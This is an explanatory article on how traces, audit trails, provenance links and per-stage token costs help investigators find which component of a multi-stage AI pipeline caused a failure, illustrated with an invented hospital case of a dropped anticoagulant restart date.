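# Logging and audit trails for finding which component of an AI pipeline failed

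## What a multi-stage AI pipeline is and what attributing a failure means

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a system that produces one result by passing work through several stages, at least one of which is an AI model. An insurer that automates its replies to customers' letters might use one stage to find the relevant policy, another to draft the reply and a third to check the draft. Each stage has its own input, instruction and output. Developers divide the work this way because a narrow job is easier to specify and test than a broad one, and because some jobs, such as looking up a record, don't need a language model. The drawback is that when a reply is wrong, nothing in it shows which stage caused the error.

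A component is whatever performs a stage and can be changed by engineers on its own. It may be a language model together with its prompt (the written instruction the model receives), a search index, a software tool or a human reviewer. Two stages that run on the same language model count as two components because each has its own prompt. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers usually charge by the token, so token counts largely determine what a model stage costs.

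Failure attribution means identifying the component, and where possible the step, responsible for a failed run. Most research on it concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language models with tools take turns at a task and pass messages to one another. A fixed pipeline is simpler but has the same basic difficulty. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error often goes unnoticed when it enters and surfaces only after other components have built on it. It adds that a strict sequence of stages increases the risk because an early mistake constrains every later stage.

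### An invented example: the missing restart date

An invented case will serve as the running example. A hospital uses a pipeline to write discharge summaries, the documents that tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next. It has four stages:

- The retriever fetches the patient's notes.
- The extractor turns the notes into a medication list.
- The drafter writes the summary, taking the medication section from the list.
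- The checker compares the draft with the list and passes or rejects it.

A patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, comes in for an operation. One note records that the surgical team held the drug for surgery and that the patient must restart it on day 3. The extractor lists "apixaban: held", and the draft repeats that. The checker compares the draft only with the list, finds that they match, and passes the draft. The patient goes home on day 2 with no restart instruction.

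Suppose an investigator has only the finished summary, which contains the words "apixaban: held" and no date. A pharmacist might find that suspicious, since a held drug normally comes with a plan for restarting it or a reason for stopping it altogether. But the summary would look the same if no clinician had recorded a restart date, if the retriever had missed the note containing it, if the extractor had dropped it, or if the drafter had left it out despite having it in the list. The checker might also have rejected the draft and somebody released it anyway. These possibilities call for different repairs, and the investigator cannot tell from the summary alone which of them occurred.

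The summary is also accurate on day 2, since the team has held the apixaban. A reviewer checking each sentence for false statements would find none, because the fault is an omission, which the reviewer can confirm only by looking at the note. The note shows that someone did write a date, but to get further, the investigator needs a record of what passed between the stages. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test system for AI agents that logs the complete context assembled before each model call, so that a researcher can inspect what the model received instead of guessing it from the final output.

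### Logs, traces and audit trails

A log is a chronological record of events in a system. Ordinary logs make it hard to follow a run through a pipeline, because each stage may write its own log on its own machine, with nothing to connect entries in different logs. A trace is a linked record of everything that happened in one run, from request to final output. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation.

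OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open standard for such records, describes how they are linked. Every span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. Every span except the root, which is at the top, also has the identifier of its parent, the operation it forms part of. In the hospital example, the root span would cover the whole job of writing the summary, with one child span for each of the four stages. If the extractor called its language model twice, those two calls would be children of the extraction span. A span can be valid with only names, times and identifiers, so an investigator will find the texts themselves (the notes, the list, the draft) in the trace only if the builders have attached them.

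Each span also has a status. The default is "Unset", which in OpenTelemetry means that the operation completed without an error. In the apixaban run, the retriever returned notes, the extractor returned a well-formed list, the drafter produced a draft and the checker produced a verdict. All four spans could therefore have the default status, and a dashboard would show a healthy run. Engineers call this a silent failure because the run misses its goal without raising an error.

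A trace may be enough for a pipeline's builders, but an audit trail is a chronological record kept so that other people can later establish what happened and who was responsible. It may contain the same events as a debugging log, but people outside the team must be able to rely on it. Engineers reading their own debugging log can fill gaps from memory and have little reason to suspect that a colleague altered an entry. A patient safety officer, a regulator or a court has neither advantage. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, defines an audit trail as "independently verifiable" and sufficient for reconstructing events from beginning to end. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, an old handbook from the US standards agency NIST, says the trail should include enough information to establish what events occurred and "who (or what) caused them". It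 adds that the record's integrity is particularly important when it may become legal evidence, and mentions printing and signing it daily as one precaution.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade this kind of protection in four levels:

| Level | Protection of the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone with access can change an entry without detection |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
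| 2 | Each entry is tied to its neighbours by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so that altering one breaks the chain |
| 3 | Digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it |

A developer hunting a bug can work happily at level 0. An outsider who has reason to doubt the developer probably cannot.

The contents differ too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for approvals, waivers and their reasons to be kept in the same record as technical events, and observes that existing tools for tracking models mostly serve developers. In its hypothetical example, an assistant drafts clinicians' visit notes. After a cluster of delayed follow-ups, the hospital's safety team needs to know which version was running, how its prompts and settings had changed,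 how often clinicians accepted its text with few edits, and who approved its wider use. The trace of a single run might show which version was running, but the other answers require records from many runs and from outside the software.

Published descriptions of AI agents suggest that builders have given more attention to traces than to ways of challenging what a system did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, and a way for users or affected people to challenge the system's actions clearly visible in one. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, and some controls may exist that nobody describes in public, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are in practice. The paper also argues, independently of the counts, that accountability requires a forum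 that can question an actor and demand correction, and that a log is at most evidence before that forum.

### Four questions inside "which component failed?"

Experts disagree about where a run went wrong even when they have a full record of it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three specialists independently marked the steps that induced failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and only one specialist marked 56.1% of them. The researchers attribute this to different ideas of the right way to do the task. For example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, while another accepts one that starts by writing code. The researchers deliberately gave the specialists no guiding perspective, so some of the disagreement may come from people answering different questions,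 because "which component failed?" can mean at least four different things.

To find where the first error appeared, an investigator follows the trace from the start and looks for a stage that received valid input and produced a wrong output. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses this rule to separate local errors from inherited ones, which an earlier step accounts for. In the hospital run, the restart date is in the notes but missing from the list, so it was lost at extraction, and the draft inherited the gap. The checker was supposed to catch mistakes, but it didn't introduce this one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". It is still debatable whether extraction made an error, because "Apixaban: held" is true, and whether a true but incomplete entry counts as an error depends on what the list was supposed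 to contain.

The research literature has mostly settled on a counterfactual way to attribute a failure, which is to find the single change that would have saved the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark of failed runs, defines Z(τ) as 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t, τ′ is the run that results from correcting that mistake, keeping everything before it unchanged, and letting the later steps follow correctly from the correction. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause, a convention that *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still follows.

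If the extractor had written "apixaban: held, restart day 3", the date would presumably have reached the patient. But a checker that compared the draft with the notes would probably have rejected the draft, which would also have prevented the failure if somebody then fixed the summary before the patient left. The earliest-error rule selects the extractor by convention. A hospital deciding what to repair could reasonably prefer to change the checker, which might then catch other omissions as well. The formal definition excludes that option if the checker did what its instruction asked, because the definition covers only mistakes and the checker made none.

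In some runs, no single change would have prevented the failure. For these, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the correction that reduces the failure most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), allows for "diffuse causation", where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no step is decisive.

Finding out which component broke its instructions requires the instructions as well as the outputs. The checker compared the draft with the list, as its instruction required. The drafter took the medication entry from the list. Whether the extractor followed its instructions depends on the wording of its prompt. If the prompt asked for each drug and its current status, "apixaban: held" was a correct answer. If it also asked for planned changes, the extractor left one out. So every component may have followed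 its instructions even though the patient went home without the date. Similarly, the NIST computer security handbook notes that a system involved in an error "may have performed exactly as instructed" because its operator made the mistake.

Some attribution methods exempt agents that only followed instructions. Under the rules in *VerifyMAS* (2026), an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions is not counted as faulty unless its own action also contributed to the failure. This would seem to clear the drafter, if copying a list counts as following an instruction. It is less clear whether it clears the checker, whose approval was the last check before the draft reached the patient.

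Only people and institutions can answer for a failure. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of responsibility: being a cause of something, having a role with tasks or duties, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. On this account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear legal or moral duties. The extractor can therefore be responsible for the missing date in the sense of having caused it, while the duty to put things right falls on a person or institution.

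Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that produced the outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised the agent's action. An organisation can succeed at the first and fail at the second, for instance when an agent acts through an account that several people share. In the hospital example, the candidates include the supplier of the extractor, the team that designed the medication list, whoever approved the pipeline for use on patients, and any clinician who signed the summary. A trace of the run would identify the four components, but it would not normally show who decided that the checker should see only the list, a decision that may predate the patient's admission by months.

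## What to record at each stage

For a trace to show where the apixaban restart date disappeared, each span must record the stage's input and output and the component's version and settings. The hamel.dev practitioner guide *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025) recommends logging a workflow from its first trigger to its final business outcome, including human approvals and database writes as well as model calls.

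### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run and step identifiers | Which run does this entry belong to, and which operation within the run? |
| Parent step | Which larger operation was this one part of? |
| Component and version | What performed the stage, and has anyone changed it since the last good run? |
| Prompt template version | Which wording of the instruction was in use? |
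| Full input as the model received it | What could the component have known? |
| Retrieved documents, their scores and the index version | Did the search find the right document, and how highly did it rank? |
| Sampling settings | How much might the output vary between identical calls? |
| Raw output before parsing | Did the model make the mistake, or did the code that processed its answer? |
| Tool arguments and results | Did the model ask for the wrong thing, or did the tool return the wrong thing? |
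| Errors | Did the operation fail or stop early? |
| Retries | Were there earlier attempts, and why did the software discard them? |
| Human edits | Which words did a person change, and who was it? |

Start and end times belong in every span too, as do the token counts from which a team works out what each stage cost.

The full input is worth recording even if the record already has the template version and the documents, because the code that combines them can introduce errors. If a patient's notes are too long for the model, for instance, the code may cut off the end, which may contain the restart date. Only the assembled text shows whether the model received that date.

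The raw output is also worth recording because software usually converts a model's answer into a fixed format before passing it on. If the hospital's format has room only for a drug and a status, the extractor's model could write "held, restart day 3" and the conversion could discard "restart day 3". An investigator who has only the converted list would then blame the model for a mistake in the code.

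The list includes sampling settings because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Knowing the temperature helps an investigator judge whether a bad output was a one-off, but it isn't enough to repeat a run exactly.

An invented span for the extraction stage might look like this:

```
run:               run-4471
step:              step-3
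parent step:       step-1 (write discharge summary)
time:              14:02:07 to 14:02:11
component:         extractor, version 2.4
model:             model-a, release of 2 March
prompt template:   medication-list, version 7
source documents:  note-12 (score 0.91), note-15 (score 0.78)
index version:     1 April
input:             "List each drug and its current status."
                   note-12: "Apixaban held for surgery.
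                   Restart on day 3."
                   note-15: "Paracetamol as needed."
temperature:       0
raw output:        apixaban | held
                   paracetamol | as needed
parsed output:     apixaban: held; paracetamol: as needed
tool calls:        none
errors:            none
retries:           0
human edits:       none
```

This span shows where the restart date was lost, which the finished summary alone could not show. The date is in the input, so the retriever found the right note. It is missing from the raw output, so the model left it out before the parsing code ran. The template's instruction covered only current status, so the model followed it correctly. A team with this record would probably rewrite the instruction before considering buying a better model.

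### TraceElephant: how much the inputs help

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what an investigator loses when the record leaves out inputs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs out of 380 collected from three systems. Of these failures, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; 91 from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team; and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. SWE-Agent is included because the benchmark treats its planning and tool-use modules as components.

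Each trace begins with metadata about the whole run: the task and the system's name, design documents, code, and agents with their prompts and tools. Each step then has its own record, which contains the step number, the agent's name and identifier, the complete input and the response. If the agent used a tool, the record also contains the tool's name, arguments, result and status. In the researchers' example, a system plans a three-day trip to Walt Disney World, and the record for the ticket search contains both the query and the text returned. The schema has no separate fields for retries, index versions or human edits, which matter more in a working hospital than in a benchmark.

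Three people experienced in debugging such systems marked the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable, whereas the older Who&When benchmark uses the earliest error. If a later verifier was explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and missed it, the verifier's step is decisive, because the run was recoverable until then. This rule would attribute the missing restart date to a checker instructed to compare the draft with the notes, but probably not to the hospital's checker, which had no such instructions.

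Before the annotators discussed uncertain cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So even the human labels are less reliable for steps than for components.

The researchers then had language models look for the responsible component and step, first with the full trace and then with parts of it removed. The best of the methods that only read the trace was an agent that could scan all the outputs and open the input and output of any step it chose. Its results were:

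| What the method could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure, that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%", is a relative gain. With full traces, the method's accuracy at finding the right step rises from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points, so it would still get about 70 of 100 failed runs wrong. Its accuracy at finding the component rises by 12 percentage points, a relative gain of 22%.

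Removing the inputs alone lowers step accuracy by 11 points and removing the metadata alone lowers it by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 13. This is probably because the two overlap, as an agent's prompt can appear in both. A simpler method, which gave a model the whole trace at once, showed much the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 28% to 16%.

These percentages come from GPT-4o, now an old model, and the researchers also gave it the correct answer to each task or the result of its tests. Without that help, the best trace-reading method found the right step in 26% of runs. A method that had the answers and could also re-run the system from suspected steps reached 33%. Current models would probably do better on all these tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to what automated attribution can do today. The loss from missing inputs may well persist, though, because even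 a stronger model can't read an unrecorded prompt.

The benchmark also gives some idea of which steps to record most carefully. Components that dealt with the outside world, by browsing the web or editing code, caused roughly half of the failures, which is a good reason to keep tool arguments and results in full. In Magentic-One, attribution was right for only 8% of failures whose decisive step came in the first third of the run, compared with 52% in the last third. The researchers suggest that early planning mistakes show no symptoms until later work fails.

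They also went back to the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of these, or about 39 runs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs. The figure rests on their own judgement, but it doesn't depend on how capable GPT-4o is. In one example, they restored the inputs by rerunning the original system, which mostly removed the ambiguity. Outputs may have been enough in the other four-fifths, so a team that has only outputs should still look at them.

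### How OpenTelemetry represents a stage

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for generative AI that builders can use instead of inventing their own format. The conventions fix the names and meanings of fields so that different tools can read the same trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines different kinds of span for a model call, a search and a tool call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an operation for running a whole workflow and spans for running an agent, with fields for the agent's name and version.

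By default, a model-call span's name is the operation followed by the model, as in "chat gpt-4". If the hospital's extractor, drafter and checker all use the same model, their three spans will have the same name. The builders can tell the calls apart by wrapping each one in an agent span with its own name, or by adding a field that identifies the component.

The conventions also grade each field by how strongly they call for it. The main ones, as they stood in April 2026, are:

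| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Operation; for model calls, the provider |
| Required under a condition | Type of error, if there was one; model requested, if available; random seed, if the request had one |
| Recommended | Model that answered; temperature; reason the model stopped; token counts |
| Opt-in | Instructions, input and output messages; search query and retrieved documents; tool arguments and results |

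Almost all the information used to solve the apixaban case is in the bottom row. OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers not to capture this content by default because it is often large and sensitive. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, explains that a single setting controls this and defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. A team that installed the standard tools and changed nothing would have a trace showing that the extractor ran for four seconds and stopped normally, and how many tokens it used. The trace would help the team find a slow stage, but it would be almost no help in finding a lost sentence.

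Opting in still leaves some information unrecorded. The convention for retrieved documents calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each, but not the text. The April conventions for model, search and tool spans have no fields for prompt template versions, search index versions or human edits. Builders have to add their own fields for these.

Holloran explains that a model-call span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call. Such a span records the right total time, but it can hide several attempts. If the hospital's software asks the extractor again whenever its answer is badly formatted, the discarded answer may be the one that contained the restart date. A child span for each attempt would preserve that answer.

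Holloran reports that in December 2026 everything in OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. One name apparently has changed, since the field for tokens written to a provider's cache is `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` in the April text and `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens` in Holloran's post. A dashboard that queries the old name would show no data for new traces, and people might not notice. The conventions have also moved to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only directs readers there. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, recommends adopting the conventions "with version awareness", which seems sensible. A team should record which version each trace follows, so that someone reading it two years later knows what the fields mean.

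### Provenance links from output to source

A parent identifier shows which operation contained another, but not where a text went. The extractor's and drafter's spans have the same parent, so their parent identifiers don't show that the drafter worked from the extractor's list. To show this, the record needs provenance links, which connect a piece of data to the data it came from.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026) surveys research on provenance in language models and describes graphs that document how information flows through complex systems. Most of the survey concerns training data, which is hard to trace because a model's parameters don't link back to the texts it learned from. Links within a pipeline are much easier to record, because the builders' own code passes each text from one stage to the next and can log the identifiers.

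In the hospital example, the code could record that the drafter's input was the output of step 3, and that step 3 worked from notes 12 and 15. A finer link would connect the entry "apixaban: held" to a particular sentence in note 12. Ordinary code usually can't make that link, so the extractor's model would have to quote the sentence, and it could quote the wrong one. A program can check that the quoted sentence exists in the note, but checking whether it supports the entry is harder and may need a person or another model.

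Links work best for tracing false statements. If the summary gave the wrong dose, an investigator could follow the links back from it until they reached a stage whose sources had the right dose. An omission leaves no statement to trace back, so the investigator would instead follow the links forward, from the notes towards the summary. The entry "apixaban: held" would link to "Apixaban held for surgery" in the notes, but the next sentence, "Restart on day 3", would have no link. Software could list such unused sentences, but it would raise many false alarms because most sentences in a patient's notes don't belong in a medication list.

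### Choosing what to keep and where to capture it

Storing every trace can be expensive for a busy service, and keeping only a random sample is an obvious way to reduce the cost. A sample is fine for finding faults that recur. If a fault affects 1% of 10,000 runs, a random 10% of the traces will include about ten of the 100 faulty ones, which is probably enough to see the pattern. But if an investigator needs to know what happened to one patient, there is a 90% chance that the trace was not kept.

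Keeping every trace that contains an error doesn't solve this, because it misses silent failures. Deciding at the start of a run is no better, since nobody knows then how it will end. For a pipeline like the hospital's, where any single run might need investigating, the safer choice is to keep everything for at least as long as a complaint might take to arrive. (How long that is, and who may read the record, are partly legal questions.)

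OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the texts. The default is not to record them. The second is to put them directly on the spans, which suits testing environments and others where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. For production systems with sensitive or high-volume data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the texts elsewhere and putting references to them on the spans, so that patients' notes can have stricter access controls than timing data. The conventions also provide for an upload step that runs whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so a team can sample its timing data and still save all the texts.

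A logged reference should point to a saved copy or a fixed version of the text. Suppose the extractor's span refers to note 12 in the live patient record, and a clinician corrects the note the next day. An investigator who follows the reference will read text that the extractor never saw. Storing a hash of the original text beside the reference would let the investigator detect the change.

Few measurements of overhead are available to guide these choices. Chen and colleagues don't report how much delay or storage their recording added, and OpenTelemetry mentions high storage costs without quantifying them. The volume of text, at least, is easy to estimate. In many agent systems, every model call resends the whole history so far. If a run has 30 calls, about the average for Magentic-One in TraceElephant, and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total 465,000 tokens, of which only 30,000 are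 new. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would cut the volume by a factor of about 15. A fixed pipeline repeats much less text, so a hospital with a four-stage pipeline would save less this way.

The remaining choice is where to capture the data. One option is to add recording to the pipeline's own code, which can be very easy. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows a single line of Python that records calls made through OpenAI's software library, though capturing the texts requires a further setting. Adding recording to a whole agent framework is harder. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes finding suitable places in the framework's code, mapping its operations to OpenTelemetry's conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing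 whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

The other option is to intercept the traffic between the pipeline and its models. Chen and colleagues did this for TraceElephant with a program that logged each request, forwarded it to the model and logged the response. They didn't have to change the three systems' code, and the requests they logged were necessarily the ones the model received. But the program had to identify the speaking agent from labels such as "Planner:" in the text, and it recorded only the tool use it could observe.

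Other ways of capturing traces also require no changes to the pipeline's code. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that collects traces from running Linux programs, starting with basics such as request rates, errors and delays. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, the model provider Anthropic began a public test of trace export from its platform in October 2026.

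Interception at the model misses everything that happens outside the model calls. If the hospital's parsing code dropped the restart date, an intercepted record would show the date in the extractor's answer but not in the drafter's input. The investigator could tell that the date was lost between the two calls, but not which line of code lost it. If a clinician edited the summary after the last model call, the record would not show the edit. Most builders will therefore want to intercept the model calls and write their own code to log the parsing, the search index and the human decisions.

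### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. It is safer to treat this text as one more output than as an account of why the model answered as it did. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, and an input can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Recorded reasoning is much more useful when an investigator can check it against the input. Suppose the extractor's reasoning had included the sentence "The notes give no restart plan". An investigator without the input would suspect the retriever of missing a note, but one who had it could see that the notes gave the restart date and that the reasoning misdescribed them.

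Chen and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing TraceElephant with Who&When. Who&When's logs may contain snippets of reasoning, but they don't show the prompt, message history or tool results each agent had when it acted. With the same underlying model, methods found the right step in 12.5% to 13.5% of Who&When failures, close to the 16% in TraceElephant after the researchers removed inputs and metadata. They conclude that the missing context is the important gap, whether or not the transcript includes reasoning. They did not test removing the reasoning while keeping the inputs, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning adds to a full trace.

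Reasoning is still worth recording because it can suggest what to test. If the extractor had written "The instruction asks for current status, so I will leave out the restart plan", the investigator would have reason to suspect the wording of template version 7. The recorded instruction and output are consistent with that explanation, but a better test would be to rerun the stage on the same notes with an instruction that also asks for planned changes, and see whether the date appears. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the record should also include whether the text is the original.

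## Recording the cost of each stage and using it as evidence

Per-stage cost means the tokens, money and time that one stage used in one run, including retries. Even a trace that omits the text of prompts and responses, as OpenTelemetry's traces do by default, usually records the number of input and output tokens for each model call. Teams mostly use these counts to control spending, but the counts are also evidence about a failure because they narrow down what a stage can have read and written.

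### Calculating the cost of a stage

The money is a sum over every call that the stage made to a model:

```
stage cost = sum over all calls of
               uncached input tokens × price of uncached input
             + cached input tokens   × price of cached input
             + output tokens         × price of output
```

Each price is the one that applied on the date of the call. Cached input is the opening part of a prompt that the provider has already processed for an earlier call and can reuse, usually at a lower price. Output includes reasoning tokens, which providers generally charge for even when they don't show the reasoning. Retries count as calls because a provider charges for both a badly formatted answer and its replacement. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) also log the tokens written to the cache, which some providers price separately, in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*

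A cost calculation that ignores caching can be badly wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had a model judge each clinical note eight times with the same prompt. In a test of the caching, the input for eight calls cost about 3.1 times as much as the input for one. A formula with a single price for all input would have given a figure of eight times as much.

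For the hospital's discharge summary, suppose all four stages use a language model (the retriever uses one to write its searches). The model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and nothing is cached or retried.

| Stage | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Stage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6,000 | 200 | $0.012 | $0.002 | $0.014 |
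| Extraction | 40,000 | 1,500 | $0.080 | $0.015 | $0.095 |
| Drafting | 2,500 | 900 | $0.005 | $0.009 | $0.014 |
| Checking | 3,500 | 300 | $0.007 | $0.003 | $0.010 |
| Whole run | 52,000 | 2,900 | $0.104 | $0.029 | $0.133 |

Retrieval and drafting cost the same, but most of the retrieval cost comes from input and most of the drafting cost from output. A record of only the stage totals would hide this difference. *Agent ATO* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent that both used many tokens. In one, the model had written a long passage of reasoning in which it kept reconsidering how to make a repair, so the reasoning needs to change. In the other, the agent had read large files, so it needs smaller reads.

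The checking row helps explain the missing restart date. The extractor read about 40,000 tokens of notes, but the checker read only 3,500 tokens in all, so it can't have received the full notes. The other rows show that the extractor's list was 1,500 tokens long and the draft was 900. The checker's instructions take up the remaining 1,100, which leaves no room for even one note. An investigator could work this out from a trace that contained no text, as long as the prompt template was available to measure.

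The sum is only as accurate as the token counts in it. If the extractor had used 600 of its 1,500 output tokens for reasoning, which the software doesn't pass on to the checker, the list would have been 900 tokens long, leaving 600 tokens of the checker's input unexplained, enough for a short note. So it's worth recording reasoning tokens separately even if they cost the same as other output. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so counts from two models match only roughly.

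### Dated prices and shared work

Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that the same usage can cost different amounts depending on the model version, the pricing date and the billing rules. Suppose the hospital's provider halves its prices in June. If the record holds only dollars, the extraction stage's cost drops by half that month, and an investigator might suspect that the stage has started receiving half as many notes. If the record holds only tokens and a dashboard applies the current price to all of them, the May figures no longer match the May invoice. The record should therefore include both the token count and the price when the tokens were used.

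*AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes a researcher through a literature review in several model stages. Each usage record contains the model, the stage, the token counts, the calculated cost and the time taken. When a price changes, the software puts an end date on the old price and adds the new one as a separate row, so the old price remains available.

Recording token counts alongside dollar costs also lets other people check the arithmetic. AgentR's evaluation reports a total of $0.0024 for 72 model calls, but at the token counts and prices it lists, the calls would have cost about $0.044, roughly 18 times as much. Its estimate for the same work on a more expensive model, $0.71, is close to what the token counts imply, so the mistake is probably in the calculated costs or the cheaper model's price.

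AgentR's cost logging also has two gaps. Its cost formula has no term for cached input, and it writes a usage record only when a call succeeds. The evaluation has one usage record for each of its 72 model jobs, so either no job needed a second call or the log omitted the extra calls. It is safer to write a record whenever the provider reports usage, even if the software then rejects the answer.

Some work serves several runs, as when the extractor runs once for two documents because the hospital uses the same medication list for the discharge summary and a letter to the family doctor. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) argues that requests with the same opening text should share equally the cost of processing it. The argument uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that assigns each participant the cost it adds, averaged over every order in which the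 participants could arrive. Only the first request adds the cost of the shared text, and each request comes first in the same number of orders. The paper measures energy, but the reasoning also applies to money.

How the cost of shared stages is assigned can change the figures a great deal. In the main pipeline that Fox and colleagues tested, two of the stages run once per consultation. The pipeline costs $0.45 per note if a consultation has one note, and $0.14 if the cost of those stages is spread over an average of 4.21 notes. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one a report uses. Investigators have a greater need to know which run executed the stage. If a stage reused an earlier result, its span should mark the reuse and link to the original, or the zero cost will make it look as if the stage was skipped.

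### Faults that show in the cost, and faults that don't

In a fixed pipeline, each stage does much the same job in every run, so a team can learn what its normal costs are. Departures from normal have innocent explanations as well as worrying ones:

| Pattern | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar calls in one stage | A loop or repeated retries | A long or difficult case |
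| Input far below normal | Missing documents | A patient with few notes |
| Input stuck at the same maximum in many runs | Software cutting off long texts | A limit that removes only irrelevant text |
| Output far below normal | A stage doing too little | A short answer that is correct |
| No tokens | A skipped stage | A result reused from an earlier run |

Retries can point to a fault in the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues compared several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Three of them started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries across many runs. One of the three also offered the model a timeout setting that the harness itself rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. A cost report would have listed the extra tokens under the model's name, but the researchers found the causes by inspecting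 the harnesses.

A counter that looks only for exact retries will miss most repetition. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, such retries made up at most 1.3% of calls, but with one harness, 32% of tool calls repeated the function and arguments of an earlier call in the same run. These repeats didn't make the runs fail, so nobody will notice them without looking for them. The engineers in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) found repeated tool calls and agents that had stopped making progress by watching runs live during development.

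A missing stage can be the clearest sign that a run failed. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 200 runs in which AI agents looked for security flaws in real software. An agent succeeded if it produced an input that crashed the program. In 38 runs, the researchers found no sign that the agent had tested a candidate input, and all 38 failed. This is unsurprising, but checking for a zero in the column for testing would have identified more than half of the study's 67 failures.

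Cost can't reveal a fluent wrong answer of normal length. If the extractor had written "held, restart day 3" instead of "held", its output would have been about five tokens longer and cost $0.00005 more. Medication lists vary far more than that between patients. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A system answering a question about a restaurant used 9,534 tokens, close to the average of 8,152 for questions of that difficulty. All its searches worked and it finished normally, but the evidence it had collected barely supported its answer.

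A high total is also weak evidence. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running computer systems, found that token use did not predict success across its configurations. *ProbeAgent* (2026) found a correlation of 0.50 between token use and failure rate across 13 configurations (p = 0.08), but could not tell whether token use contributed to failure or hard tasks led to both. Comparisons within one task can be more useful. On one SWE-Marathon task, successful runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones. The hospital could similarly compare runs of the extraction stage on patients whose notes are of similar length.

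### The cost of checking clinical notes for omissions

The hospital might respond to the missing date by giving the checker the notes. At the prices above, the extra 40,000 input tokens would add 8 cents to the cost of a summary, raising it by 60% to about 21 cents. The study by Fox and colleagues, published in August 2026, suggests that adding the notes might not be enough.

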